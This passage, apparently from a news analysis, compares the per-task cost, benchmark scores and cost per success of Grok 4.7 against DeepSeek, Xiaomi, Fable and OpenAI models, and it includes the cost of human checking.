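Grok was never the cheapest option, but it cost about the same as some rivals. In July, Grok 4.5 cost $0.31 per task, a cent less than the Chinese model GLM-5.2, and in August Grok 4.6 and Kimi K3 both cost $0.84. The programmer Simon Willison pointed to a chart from Artificial Analysis on which DeepSeek V4 Flash cost roughly $0.028 per task, about a thirtieth of Grok 4.6's cost, and scored 50 to Grok's 61.

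DeepSeek's next version, V4.1 Flash, costs more per token but is still far cheaper than Grok 4.7, and its rates fall by half at off-peak hours. In the example with rereading, it would have to use about eleven times as many tokens as Grok to cost the same. It scored three points less than Grok 4.7 on version 5 of the Index. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 Pro, released the day after Grok, is about as cheap as V4.1 Flash and scored five points less than Grok.

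Pillai argued that distrust of Chinese developers protects Grok from this competition. That is true of customers who would have to send those developers their data. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo-V2.6 Pro can be downloaded under the permissive MIT licence, so a business with suitable hardware can run them without doing so. It would have to pay for the hardware, and some organisations ban Chinese models however they are run.

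### When Grok 4.7 saves money

The easiest way for customers to save money is to leave the model on its default setting. Moving from high to xhigh added about a dollar per task in September and did not change the score on version 5 of the Index. It did raise the CursorBench score by 2.4 points, which may justify the extra cost for difficult programming.

Grok 4.7 is cheaper than Fable 5.1, but by less once failed attempts are counted. On the Index, an attempt with Grok cost about half as much as one with Fable. SpaceXAI reported success rates on Terminal-Bench 4.0 of 38.0% for Grok and 57.9% for Fable. Assuming those success rates and the Index's cost per attempt, each success (cost divided by success rate) would cost $9.84 with Grok and $13.18 with Fable, making Grok about a quarter cheaper.

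If a person also has to check each attempt, the two models cost the same when each check costs about $3.70, or less than four minutes of work at $60 an hour. If checks take longer than that, Fable is cheaper. The calculation combines figures from two sets of tests and assumes that repeated attempts eventually succeed, which probably makes the weaker model look cheaper than it is.

Grok 4.7 is cheaper than Fable 5.1 when software can check the result automatically, as with code that has good tests. It can also be cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol on short requests that need little rereading, and apparently on programming inside Cursor. For long agentic jobs in other software, OpenAI's models were cheaper in the September measurements, including the one SpaceXAI used to illustrate Grok's low price.
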